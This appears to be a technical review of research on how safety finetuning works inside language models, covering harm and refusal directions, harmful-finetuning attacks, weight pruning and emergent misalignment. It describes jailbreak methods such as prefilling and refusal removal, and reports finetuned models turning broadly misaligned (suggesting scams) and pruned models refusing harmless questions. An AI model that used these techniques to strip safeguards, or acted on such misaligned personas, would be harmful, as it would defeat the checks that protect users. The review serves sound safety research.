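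They found similar clusters of safe and unsafe inputs in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, especially in the deeper layers. They compared the pretrained version of each model with its chat version, so the difference includes the effects of everything Meta did after pretraining. The two kinds of input are further apart in the chat versions, but this doesn't show that safety finetuning taught the models to recognise harm.

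In the artificial language, successful jailbreaks barely triggered ΔW, and their activations resembled those of safe inputs. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model processes them as if they were safe. This conclusion needs qualifying for real chat models, because Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks leave the harm signal high.

### Decomposing the shift in activations

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in what finetuning had changed, instead of comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, using supervised finetuning in one run and DPO in another. Half of the training data was harmless requests. The average score for harmful answers to jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

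At each layer they recorded the activation x at the first token of the reply before finetuning, and x′ after it. They then fitted the matrix M and the constant vector c that best predict one from the other:

x′ ≈ Mx + c

If finetuning had changed nothing, M would be the identity matrix I and c would be zero. Singular value decomposition of M − I splits the change into perpendicular components, ordered by size. Pan and colleagues describe each component by its input direction in the original activations.

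Suppose activations have two dimensions, harm and refusal, and finetuning moves (2, 0) to (2, 1.6) but leaves (0, 0) unchanged. M − I then has a single component, which adds 0.8 times the value on the harm axis to the value on the refusal axis. This is a new link between harm and refusal, but the method would return the harm axis. It would also miss a uniform shift towards refusal, because the constant term c would absorb it.

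In the real model, one component of the change at each layer was much larger than the others. In the later layers, this dominant direction predicted refusal nearly as well as an ordinary refusal direction did. Removing it at layer 25 eliminated the finetuned model's ability to refuse. Among the 100 largest components at each layer, others also predicted refusal well, although their cosines with the ordinary refusal direction were near zero. The same search through the components of the model's activations found nothing comparable, so the success isn't just the result of trying 100 candidates.

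Pan and colleagues interpreted the components using relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides a value among the earlier parts that contributed to it. The table gives results for layer 14. Its words come from a handmade jailbreak about divisive ideologies, and its last column shows how much each component contributes to the dominant component at layer 25.

| Component at layer 14 | Words with the most influence | Contribution at layer 25 |
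|---|---|---|
| 1 (dominant) | "divisive", "ideologies" | 0.517 |
| 2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5 | "Chat", "G", "PT" | 0.094 |
| 6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | 0.086 |

The dominant component responds to the harmful subject and contributes to the later refusal, which is consistent with it linking recognition to refusal. The smaller components respond to how the request is framed. Hypothetical wording makes refusal less likely, while mentioning ChatGPT, which is common in role-play jailbreaks, makes it more likely.

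Component 6 gives the clearest evidence that the model learned to recognize something new. It responds to prompts that combine an imaginary scenario with a request to begin with a cheerful agreement, a combination typical of one automated jailbreak method. When Pan and colleagues removed this component, the model could no longer refuse that method's prompts but still refused other jailbreaks. So finetuning taught the model to detect one way of disguising a harmful request rather than the harm itself, which may not help when the disguise is different.

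The starting model had safety training before the experiment, so it could already recognize harm at a basic level. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a feature the model already had wouldn't appear in the shift. Their results show how a model extends its refusals to jailbreaks, but may not show how it first learned to refuse.

They also found that the effective rank of the shift varied with depth. With supervised finetuning, it was 1 throughout the first ten layers and peaked around layer 20. They take the low rank in the early layers as a sign that training added no new directions there. But effective rank doesn't depend on the overall size of the change, so a large change along one direction would also give a rank of 1.

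### Which layers change

If safety finetuning taught a model to recognize new kinds of harm, we might expect large changes in the early or middle layers, where a model works out what a request means. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared safety training with training on logical inference, arithmetic and software tool use. Each run started from the same instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which is much smaller than most models used in research on harm directions. The safety run used 2,000 refusal examples.

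Chopra compared the activations before and after training, both directly and through a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of the three larger runs.

| Training | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
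| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |

The features changed much more than the activations. This can happen when a large part of the activation stays constant. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but a feature that reads the second number would be active on only one of them. A high cosine between activations therefore doesn't show that finetuning left the model's concepts unchanged.

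Chopra concludes that safety training, unlike training on the other tasks, disproportionately affects the earlier layers. Chopra split the change in activations into perpendicular directions, moved the original activations along each one, and counted how many SAE features switched on or off. Directions that switched unusually many features counted as outliers. Safety training had three outliers at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The other tasks had one at layer 7, and arithmetic and tool use had more at layer 22.

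The three directions could have resulted from the selection procedure. Chopra kept only enough directions to account for 90% of the change, and in the safety run the largest one accounted for 89.3% at layer 7. If adding two more brought the total above 90%, none of the three could have reached the outlier threshold of 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A fallback rule, which selects up to five directions when none reaches the threshold, would then have selected all three.

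Safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7 by the simpler measure in the table, as did training on the other tasks. The claim that safety training acts mainly on early layers therefore needs confirmation, preferably in larger models. The claim also fits poorly with Jain and colleagues' finding that separation was clearest in deeper layers.

### How harmful finetuning undoes refusal

Reversing safety training gives further evidence about what it changed. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) finetuned five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The probability that a reply to a harmful request would open with any of 22 refusal phrases fell from 0.52–0.92 in the original models to 0.03–0.07 in the finetuned ones.

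The models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as they could in Zhao and colleagues' similar experiment. In the three models that Tian and colleagues probed, harm probes kept an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers, even though the models gave harmful answers to 97 to 98% of one set of cyberattack requests. This suggests that the training either broke the link between recognizing harm and refusing, or changed the output directly, without removing the models' ability to recognize harm.

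But they trained a new probe for each version of the model, and a new probe can detect harm even if the harm direction has changed. That direction rotated by an average of 54.4° across the five models, and by 72° in Llama 3.2 3B. If later layers still read the original direction, a 72° rotation would leave them with only cos 72°, or 31%, of the signal. The model could then fail to refuse even though a new probe detected harm almost perfectly. Applying the original probe to the finetuned model would show how much of the signal remains along the original direction.

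Harmful finetuning raised the models' average refusal rate on the safe questions in XSTest from 4.3% to 59.0%. Training that only made the models less likely to refuse in general should have lowered this rate. If the measurement is sound, the finetuned models could still refuse, but their refusals no longer depended on harm in the normal way, which again suggests damage to the link between harm and refusal.

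The training data also affected which part of the refusal failed. When Tian and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on harmful cybersecurity examples instead, the model kept a high probability of opening with a refusal. But for 22 of the 32 requests where this probability was at least 0.9, it went on to give harmful content. Finetuning can therefore change what follows the opening words, which a measure of the first few tokens would miss.

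The SafeHold defence treats the opening of a refusal separately from the rest. During finetuning, it adds eight trusted safety prompts and trains the model both to keep its probabilities for the first token of the reply close to those of the original model and to produce the whole refusal. The table gives the share of malicious-code requests answered harmfully, averaged over the five models.

| Version of the model | Harmful answers |
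|---|---|
| Original | 52.0% |
| Harmful finetuning, no defence | 95.1% |
| With the first token protected | 71.9% |
| With the whole refusal taught | 43.3% |
| With both (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

Protecting the first token alone recovered about half of what the models had lost in harmful training. Models trained with SafeHold did better than the original models, so the method must have taught them some new refusals as well as preserving old ones. SafeHold also reduced the average rotation of the harm direction from 54.4° to 20.4°, although its training targets concern only the output. Training on outputs can therefore also change how a model represents harm, so it is hard to tell the three effects apart using the training method alone.

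## Shared machinery behind harmful answers

Tian and colleagues needed only 300 examples to make safety-trained models answer harmful requests again. That few examples are unlikely to teach a model to write malware, threats and poisoning instructions, so most of that ability must have survived safety finetuning. A model may recognise these harms along partly separate directions but use the same weights to write about all of them.

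Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that harmful answers depend on by pruning (setting selected weights to zero). They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. If pruning the weights that support malware answers also stops a model from writing hate speech, the two kinds of answer depend on some of the same weights.

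### Finding the weights

The method starts from harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues removed refusal from a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 AdvBench requests. The loss for one request and its answer is:

L = −log p(answer | request)

The loss is low when the model is likely to give that answer. The importance score of a weight W is:

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W, averaged over all the answers

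The derivative ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes the weight by −W, so the loss changes by about −I(W). For example, a weight of 0.5 with a derivative of −0.2 has a score I(W) of −0.1. Removing it should raise the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore help produce harmful answers, and weights with positive scores work against them. The score estimates the effect of removing one weight at a time, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination.

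Many weights that help to write a harmful answer also help to write any answer. To protect those, the researchers computed scores on 412 harmless Alpaca instructions and their answers. Here they ignored the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction is worth keeping. They then pruned the difference between two sets:

pruned weights = (top fraction q for harmful answers) − (top fraction p for harmless answers)

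The subtraction drops every weight in the first set that is also in the second. The values of p and q were chosen on validation data to keep accuracy on trivia questions high while making harmful answers rare. The remaining weights were about 0.0005 to 0.001% of a model's parameters, which is up to about 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

In Llama, q was 0.004%. If Llama's final set is in the reported range, the subtraction removed roughly three quarters or more of the candidates. Most of the weights with the largest contribution to Llama's harmful answers would then also be important for ordinary ones, and only the rest would be separable.

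### What pruning removes

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful requests. They used its categories of adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for a full and specific harmful answer. Unpruned models refuse most of these requests, so the researchers used jailbreaks. One jailbreak, prefilling, starts the model's reply with the opening words of a harmful answer. The table gives average scores before and after pruning for three other attacks, the last of which used requests from HarmBench instead of HEx-PHI.

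| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreak with requests in ten languages | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Finetuning on ordinary harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Prompt with 256 invented examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Pruning reduced harmfulness less under a harder attack, which combined prefilling with the removal of refusal. Llama's harmfulness score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. On AdvBench requests, pruning reduced harmfulness under the same attack by more than 90% in all three models, while trivia accuracy fell by at most 10 points. The two tests may have used different values of p and q, but the gap suggests that some of the pruned weights matter mainly for requests like those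 in AdvBench.

Pruned models often went back to refusing even after a harmful opening. When they could no longer refuse, they often wrote incoherent or repetitive text. They kept most of their other abilities, which suggests that general damage was not the cause. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5 14B. Instruction following declined most, which Orgad and colleagues link to the pruned models' greater caution and needless refusals.

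Several controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. Pruning an equal number of random weights, matched for size and location in the model, changed almost nothing. Pruning the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers less, especially in the Qwen models under the hardest attack. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method, trivia accuracy and harmful answers declined together, so not every ability depends on weights that can be removed separately.

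Orgad and colleagues claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for much of the harmful behaviour. The weights aren't sufficient, because a model that keeps only them can't produce language. Writing a harmful answer also takes grammar, factual knowledge and everything else ordinary answers require.

### Transfer from one harm to another

To test whether different harms share weights, Orgad and colleagues identified weights using requests from one category of harm and measured answers to requests from another. They removed from the first category every request that also belonged to the second, a clean separation that many transfer tests lack. For example, when testing transfer from malware to privacy violation, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data.

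Pruning the weights found with any one category of harmful request substantially reduced harmful answers in the others, with few exceptions. For example, pruning the weights found with malware requests also reduced harmful answers involving hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The test used both prefilling and refusal removal, so an increase in refusals can't easily explain the result.

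The sets of weights also overlapped. The Jaccard index measures this overlap as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. In Qwen2.5 14B, the overlap was substantial between malware and physical harm but close to zero between a harm category and trivia questions. All three models showed the same contrast.

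Trivia is a weak comparison, though, because a trivia answer is a few words long, while an answer about malware or poison is usually a list of steps. Some of the overlap may come from this shared format. Subtracting the weights for ordinary instructions reduces the problem but may not eliminate it. Harmless step-by-step guides on related subjects, such as network security or the safe handling of chemicals, would be a better comparison.

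Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those for insider trading strategies, so Orgad and colleagues tested pruned models on harmless financial questions about related subjects. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on these questions from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered most of them, but the 14B model began with an apology 73% of the time and the 32B model 46% of the time. Some of the pruned weights therefore help a model comply with requests on subjects close to those it refuses, whether or not the answer is harmful. The pruned weights can't all do this, because pruning also made harmful answers rarer in models that could no longer refuse.

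### Writing about harm and understanding it

Orgad and colleagues tested whether models can still detect and explain harm without the weights they use to produce harmful answers. They pruned those weights from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. The pruned models often refused even to discuss harmful requests, so the researchers prefilled the start of the reply in all the tests below except the last.

| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
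|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Refusals to explain, without prefilling | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

Pruning nearly eliminated the models' ability to write harmful answers but left most of their ability to explain and detect harm. These abilities were only partly separate, however. After pruning, Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, and the score for Qwen's explanations fell by more than a point. Without prefilling, both pruned models refused nearly every request for an explanation, so neither would have been much use to a moderator.

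Conversely, pruning weights that support refusal left the models able to write fluent harmful answers, but it damaged their explanations of why requests were harmful. After one version of this pruning, Qwen explained that a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" is ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. The sets of weights for answering, refusing, explaining and detecting overlapped very little, with pairwise Jaccard indices below 0.033.

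The remaining abilities were harder to isolate. Pruning the explanation weights in Llama made its text about harm generally incoherent, and the researchers could not remove its ability to detect harm without also damaging its knowledge and fluency. In Qwen, they could remove detection while leaving most of the rest intact. Writing about harm is separate from refusing in both models, but detection is more separate in Qwen than in Llama.

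Refusal was also concentrated in fewer layers than the ability to write harmful answers. In Llama, pruning the refusal weights in five consecutive layers out of 32 worked as well as pruning them in every layer, and in the Qwen models, six or seven layers were enough. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers in any block of a quarter of Llama's layers fell far short of the full effect, and even half of the layers wasn't enough in either Qwen model. This fits a view in which refusal is controlled at one point in the network, while the ability to write harmful answers is spread over many layers.

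Orgad and colleagues tested whether pruning erases the knowledge behind harmful answers by finetuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples. This restored much of the harmful behaviour, so the knowledge had largely survived, but the restored answers were often less useful. When asked for a tool to write fake reviews, the unpruned Llama gave a full specification, while the pruned one gave a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored these answers 0.95 and 0.81, so its scores reflected little of the difference. A language model that rated how useful each answer would be to a malicious user gave the pruned models more low scores.

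### When the separation appears during training

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether safety training creates this separation. They pruned the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of several models by varying amounts and recorded the largest reduction in harmful answers they could achieve without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 points. Under a prefilling attack, the reduction was 57% in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 95% in the tuned version. For Qwen2.5 14B, it was above 96% in both versions, but the pretrained Qwen already refused some harmful requests, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of safety training.

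The published copies of OLMo 3 7B allow a closer look at each stage of training. For the stages that had instruction tuning, the last column of the table shows the results of the same test after refusal was removed.

| Stage of training | Reduction with prefilling | Reduction with prefilling and refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | – |
| Further pretraining on selected data | 55% | – |
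| Training on long texts | 78% | – |
| Supervised finetuning | 82% | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised finetuning, pruning reduced harmful answers mostly by making the model refuse more. When Orgad and colleagues removed the model's ability to refuse, more than half of pruning's effect disappeared. From the DPO stage on, pruning also made a model that couldn't refuse worse at writing harmful answers. They call the concentration of this ability in a small set of separable weights "mechanistic compression". They suggest that training first teaches the model to refuse and later reorganises the mechanism that produces harmful answers.

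Mistral 7B Instruct provides some support for this view. Its developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training, and with refusal removed the reduction was only 40%, so instruction tuning alone is not enough. But the OLMo sequence can't establish that DPO is the cause, because each stage adds more training of every kind. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that separating these effects would require a controlled experiment. The comparison with pretrained models is also imperfect, because these models don't reliably follow instructions and the researchers had to start the models' harmful answers with words from the tuned versions.

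This account is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that DPO reduces toxicity through small changes to nearly all neurons. Small changes in many places could still leave harmful answers dependent on fewer weights than before.

The separation also depends on model size. Among Qwen2.5 models, the 1.5B version showed none, the 7B version showed some but with a considerable loss of other abilities, and the 14B and 32B versions showed the most.

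### A search that found no safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a part of the weights specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters and found none. If such a part existed, developers could protect it while finetuning a model for another purpose.

They started from the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training. Singular value decomposition gave them the directions along which the weights had changed most. They then finetuned the aligned model, either on maths problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions:

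ΔW(kept) = P ΔW

P is the projection onto the top k directions. Keeping these directions preserved the effects of both harmful finetuning and maths training better than keeping random directions did. If the top directions were specific to safety, keeping them should have preserved the effect of harmful finetuning far better than that of maths training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude instead that any change in these directions has a large effect on behaviour.

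Training Qwen2.5 3B on maths data mixed with 20% harmful data raised its maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the change along the top half of the directions gave 65% accuracy and a harmfulness of 1.69, which is about a third of the gain in maths and two fifths of the rise in harmfulness. Removing the top directions instead lowered both together, so this kind of filter couldn't remove the harmfulness while keeping the gain in maths.

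The main directions of the weight change from harmful finetuning overlapped more with those from maths training than with those from alignment. The conclusions stayed the same when training only on safe answers, or DPO, replaced general alignment.

These results count against defences that filter finetuning through such directions. They conflict less with the pruning results than they seem to. Ponkshe and colleagues chose directions by how much training had changed the weights, while Orgad and colleagues chose individual weights by their estimated effect on harmful answers and excluded those needed for harmless ones. A set of 80,000 weights could strongly affect harmful answers and still contribute almost nothing to the main directions of change. Model size may also explain some of the disagreement, since the Qwen models in which pruning worked best were larger than any that Ponkshe and colleagues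 tested.

Their test on activations is weaker evidence. They found the main axes of variation for two sets of harmful prompts and one set of maths prompts, and the two harmful sets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths set. Large overlap doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that harm and safety are linearly inseparable. If 100 axes describe most of the variation in each set and only one concerns harm, harmful and harmless prompts could share the other 99, and a linear probe could still separate them using the one that concerns harm.

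### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment gives another way to test whether different harms share something inside a model. It occurs when a model finetuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave harmfully in response to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They published a further paper on the effect in *Nature* in 2026.

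In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight domains other than insecure code, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. (This group is unconnected with the probe study by Wang, Wei and colleagues.) Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, as insecure code had, but correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

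The experiment was repeated on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before finetuning, the model tried to answer every request, harmful or not, but its misalignment score on ordinary questions was only 7%, which came from a few narrow behaviours. Finetuning on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as the safety-trained version became after the same finetuning. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a willingness to answer harmful requests, and it doesn't depend on finetuning breaking a refusal mechanism.

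The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the only signal is a score for each answer. These scores contain much less information than a set of written examples. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

### Persona features

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much their average strength rose after the model was finetuned on wrong answers. From the top 1,000, they selected the ten that most increased misalignment when used to steer the original model, with at most 10% of its answers incoherent.

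The most effective feature, called the toxic persona feature, activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on jailbreaks that assign the model a role. Steering GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character, and steering the finetuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. The directions of the ten features were more similar to one another than those of random features, but far from identical.

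Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters. Finetuning on bad car advice rewards any internal change that makes bad advice more likely, and strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character has that effect. That character also gives bad advice about money and health, so the behaviour spreads to those topics.

Selecting features by their effect on misalignment guarantees that the chosen ones have some effect, so the steering result on the original GPT-4o isn't independent evidence. The same features also suppressed misalignment in models finetuned in different domains, which is more informative. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones without error. This rise was already visible when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the misalignment tests detected nothing.

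The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features increased errors. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve several related features with partly different effects, and the evidence on directions of harm is similarly mixed.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same kind of feature in four open models. Finetuning that made the models misaligned strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea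 that the personas come from pretraining.

Other work suggests that a very small change is enough to produce emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Turner and colleagues and Soligo and colleagues produced it by training a single rank-1 adapter, which adds b(a · x) to the output of one weight matrix. Training changes only the vectors a and b, and the addition lies along the direction b for every input x. Orgad and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues' work as evidence that emergent misalignment has a shared basis in activation space.

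*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how narrow finetuning changes activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. The two changes were moderately to highly similar, as one would expect if finetuning strengthened something general.

A small amount of further training can largely reverse the misalignment. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to almost eliminate the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. With the lengths equalised, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. It found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. The recovery in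 GPT-4o may have had a similar cause, so it is weak evidence that misalignment depends on one easily reversed feature.

### Pruning before bad finetuning

Orgad and colleagues also applied their pruning method to emergent misalignment. They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and risky investments. For each set, they finetuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 more questions. They used those answers to score the original model's weights, pruned the original model and then finetuned it on the same 5,000 examples. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the subject of the finetuning.

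Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in all three models and all three domains. Random pruning had no such effect. Pruning the weights found with one set of bad advice usually also reduced the misalignment that another set caused. The weights for the three sets overlapped more with one another than with those for trivia. Pruning sometimes had drawbacks, such as a clear loss of coding ability in Qwen2.5 14B after pruning with the extreme sports data.

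The pruned models still learned to give bad medical, sports or financial advice as well as the unpruned ones did. Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning removed the generalisation but not the narrow behaviour. This fits the persona account, since a model that can't easily strengthen a malicious character would have to learn the bad advice in some narrower way. But finetuning trained the narrow behaviour directly on 5,000 examples, which could have repaired any damage from pruning. None of those examples directly trained the broader behaviour, such as recommending scams to someone who was bored. Pruning might therefore have weakened both behaviours and finetuning restored only the narrow one.

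### Two kinds of shared weights

Both pruning experiments found weights that matter across different subjects, but the two sets of weights apparently differ. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for harmful answers and then finetuned on bad advice, emergent misalignment fell only in some cases, and by much less than when they pruned the weights they had found for reducing it.

A user who asks for poisoning instructions has already chosen the harmful goal, and the model has to supply the content. When a user only says they are bored, a misaligned model has to introduce the harm itself. The version of GPT-4o without safety training readily answers harmful requests but rarely introduces harm unprompted. The weights for harmful answers may therefore help a model carry out a harmful request, while those for emergent misalignment may affect what kind of advice or character it defaults to.

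The evidence for separate weights comes only from pruning the weights behind harmful answers and then measuring emergent misalignment. Pruning the emergent misalignment weights and then measuring answers to harmful requests would test the reverse. Another complication is that finetuning on 30 harmful examples was enough to restore much of a pruned model's ability to write harmful answers. Finetuning on the 5,000 examples of bad advice might have restored some of it too, in which case the experiment would underestimate how much emergent misalignment depends on the pruned weights.

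## Whether training on some harms covers others

Different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights, and models refuse different kinds of harmful requests along similar directions. Training a model to refuse requests about assault should therefore also affect how it responds to requests about fraud. A simple linear model shows how large that effect would be and why it might still produce no refusals.

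### One training step

Suppose a model refuses a request when the score w · x is above a threshold. Here x is the request's activation minus the average activation for harmless requests, and w is a list of weights that training adjusts. With the same logistic loss as for linear probes, one step on an assault request with activation a changes the weights by

Δw = k a

where the positive number k depends on the learning rate and on how likely the model already is to refuse. The step raises the assault request's score by k(a · a). It changes the score of a fraud request with activation f by k(a · f), so:

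(gain for fraud) / (gain for assault) = (a · f) / (a · a)

If a and f have the same length, this ratio is their cosine. For the earlier vectors, (3, 4, 0) for assault and (3, 0, 4) for fraud, it is 0.36, and the gain for fraud comes only from the first coordinate, the part the two harms share.

### Full coverage or none

Suppose the assault and fraud scores both start at 0 and the model refuses requests that score above 1. If training raises the assault score to 2, a 36% transfer raises the fraud score to 0.72, and the model still answers every fraud request. If training raises the assault score to 3, the same 36% transfer raises the fraud score to 1.08, and the model refuses every fraud request. Scores for real requests vary within a category, so the refusal rate would rise more gradually.

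Training on a few fraud examples can also bring fraud up to the threshold. When assault is at 2, fraud is 0.28 short. If all steps are the same size, closing that gap takes 14% as many steps as the assault training took, compared with 50% if there had been no assault training.

Training on several harms also helps with harms outside the training set. Suppose every harm category has the same shared part as assault and fraud, and training on n of them continues until each scores 2. A category outside the training set then scores 0.72n / (1 + 0.36(n − 1)).

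| Categories in training | Score of a category outside it | Refused (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | no |
| 2 | 1.06 | yes |
| 5 | 1.48 | yes |
| 10 | 1.70 | yes |

Increasing the weight on the shared part raises every category's score, so training relies more on that part as the number of categories grows. In this model, a developer with a fixed target for each category covers unfamiliar harms better with a varied training set than with a narrow one.

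### Where real networks differ

The linear model is only an illustration. It keeps activations fixed, while finetuning also changes the weights that produce them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a more general formula for how training on a prompt x with answer y changes the first token of the reply to another prompt x′:

Δ log p(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores on the training prompt, A converts changes in output scores into changes in log-probabilities, and η is the learning rate. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change that affects one prompt's output scores also affects the other's. It compares gradients over all the weights, whereas in the linear model it reduces to the dot product x′ · x. Two requests could therefore have a low cosine similarity at one layer and still affect each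 other strongly through the rest of the network.

The kernel K can change during training, but perhaps not by much. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites work by Ren and Sutherland, who found that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable during finetuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a cosine above 0.99 between the kernel at the start of finetuning and later on. These results support using measurements taken before training to predict transfer, but they aren't specific to harm. Even with a cosine that high, a small change in the kernel could matter for refusal.

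Later layers can merge signals that start out separate, as Park and colleagues found for category-specific components, so a cosine measured at a single middle layer may underestimate transfer. The refusal mechanism also seems to be largely shared between harms. If training on assault mainly lowers the threshold for refusing, the improvement carries over fully to fraud, whatever the cosine between the two, but the model also refuses more harmless requests.

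Some evidence comes from training that removes refusals. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when a Mistral model lost its refusals in one domain this way, the damage spread most to domains whose activations overlapped with that domain's concept vector.

### Tests across harm categories

A clean test of transfer would start with a model that has had no safety training. Researchers would finetune it to refuse one category of harm, remove any overlapping requests from the other categories, and measure refusals in those categories before and after. They could then check whether the cosines measured before training predicted the increases in refusals. No test this clean seems to have been published for current models.

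The closest is an experiment from 2024 on circuit breakers, a method that changes a model's activations instead of teaching it to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a copy of a model with the loss:

L = c₁ max(0, cos(x, x′)) + c₂ ‖y − y′‖

Here x and x′ are the original and new activations on harmful text, and y and y′ are the original and new activations on text where the model's behavior should not change. The first term pushes x′ to be at right angles to x, which stops the model from continuing a harmful answer. The second term keeps y′ close to y. Over ten test conditions, most of them jailbreaks, the average rate of harmful compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B.

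Zou and colleagues then split the harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. Each model resisted attacks best in its own category. Resistance in other categories depended largely on how close those categories were to the training data, as the linear model predicts. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, transferred further than training on cybercrime.

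That result is only moderate evidence about safety finetuning. A broad training category may contain requests that also belong to the test categories, so some of the apparent transfer may come from training directly on those harms. The chat models could already refuse some harmful requests, so the experiment measures what circuit breakers add to that ability. Closeness here also means similarity between the categories' text, not measured cosines between their harm directions.

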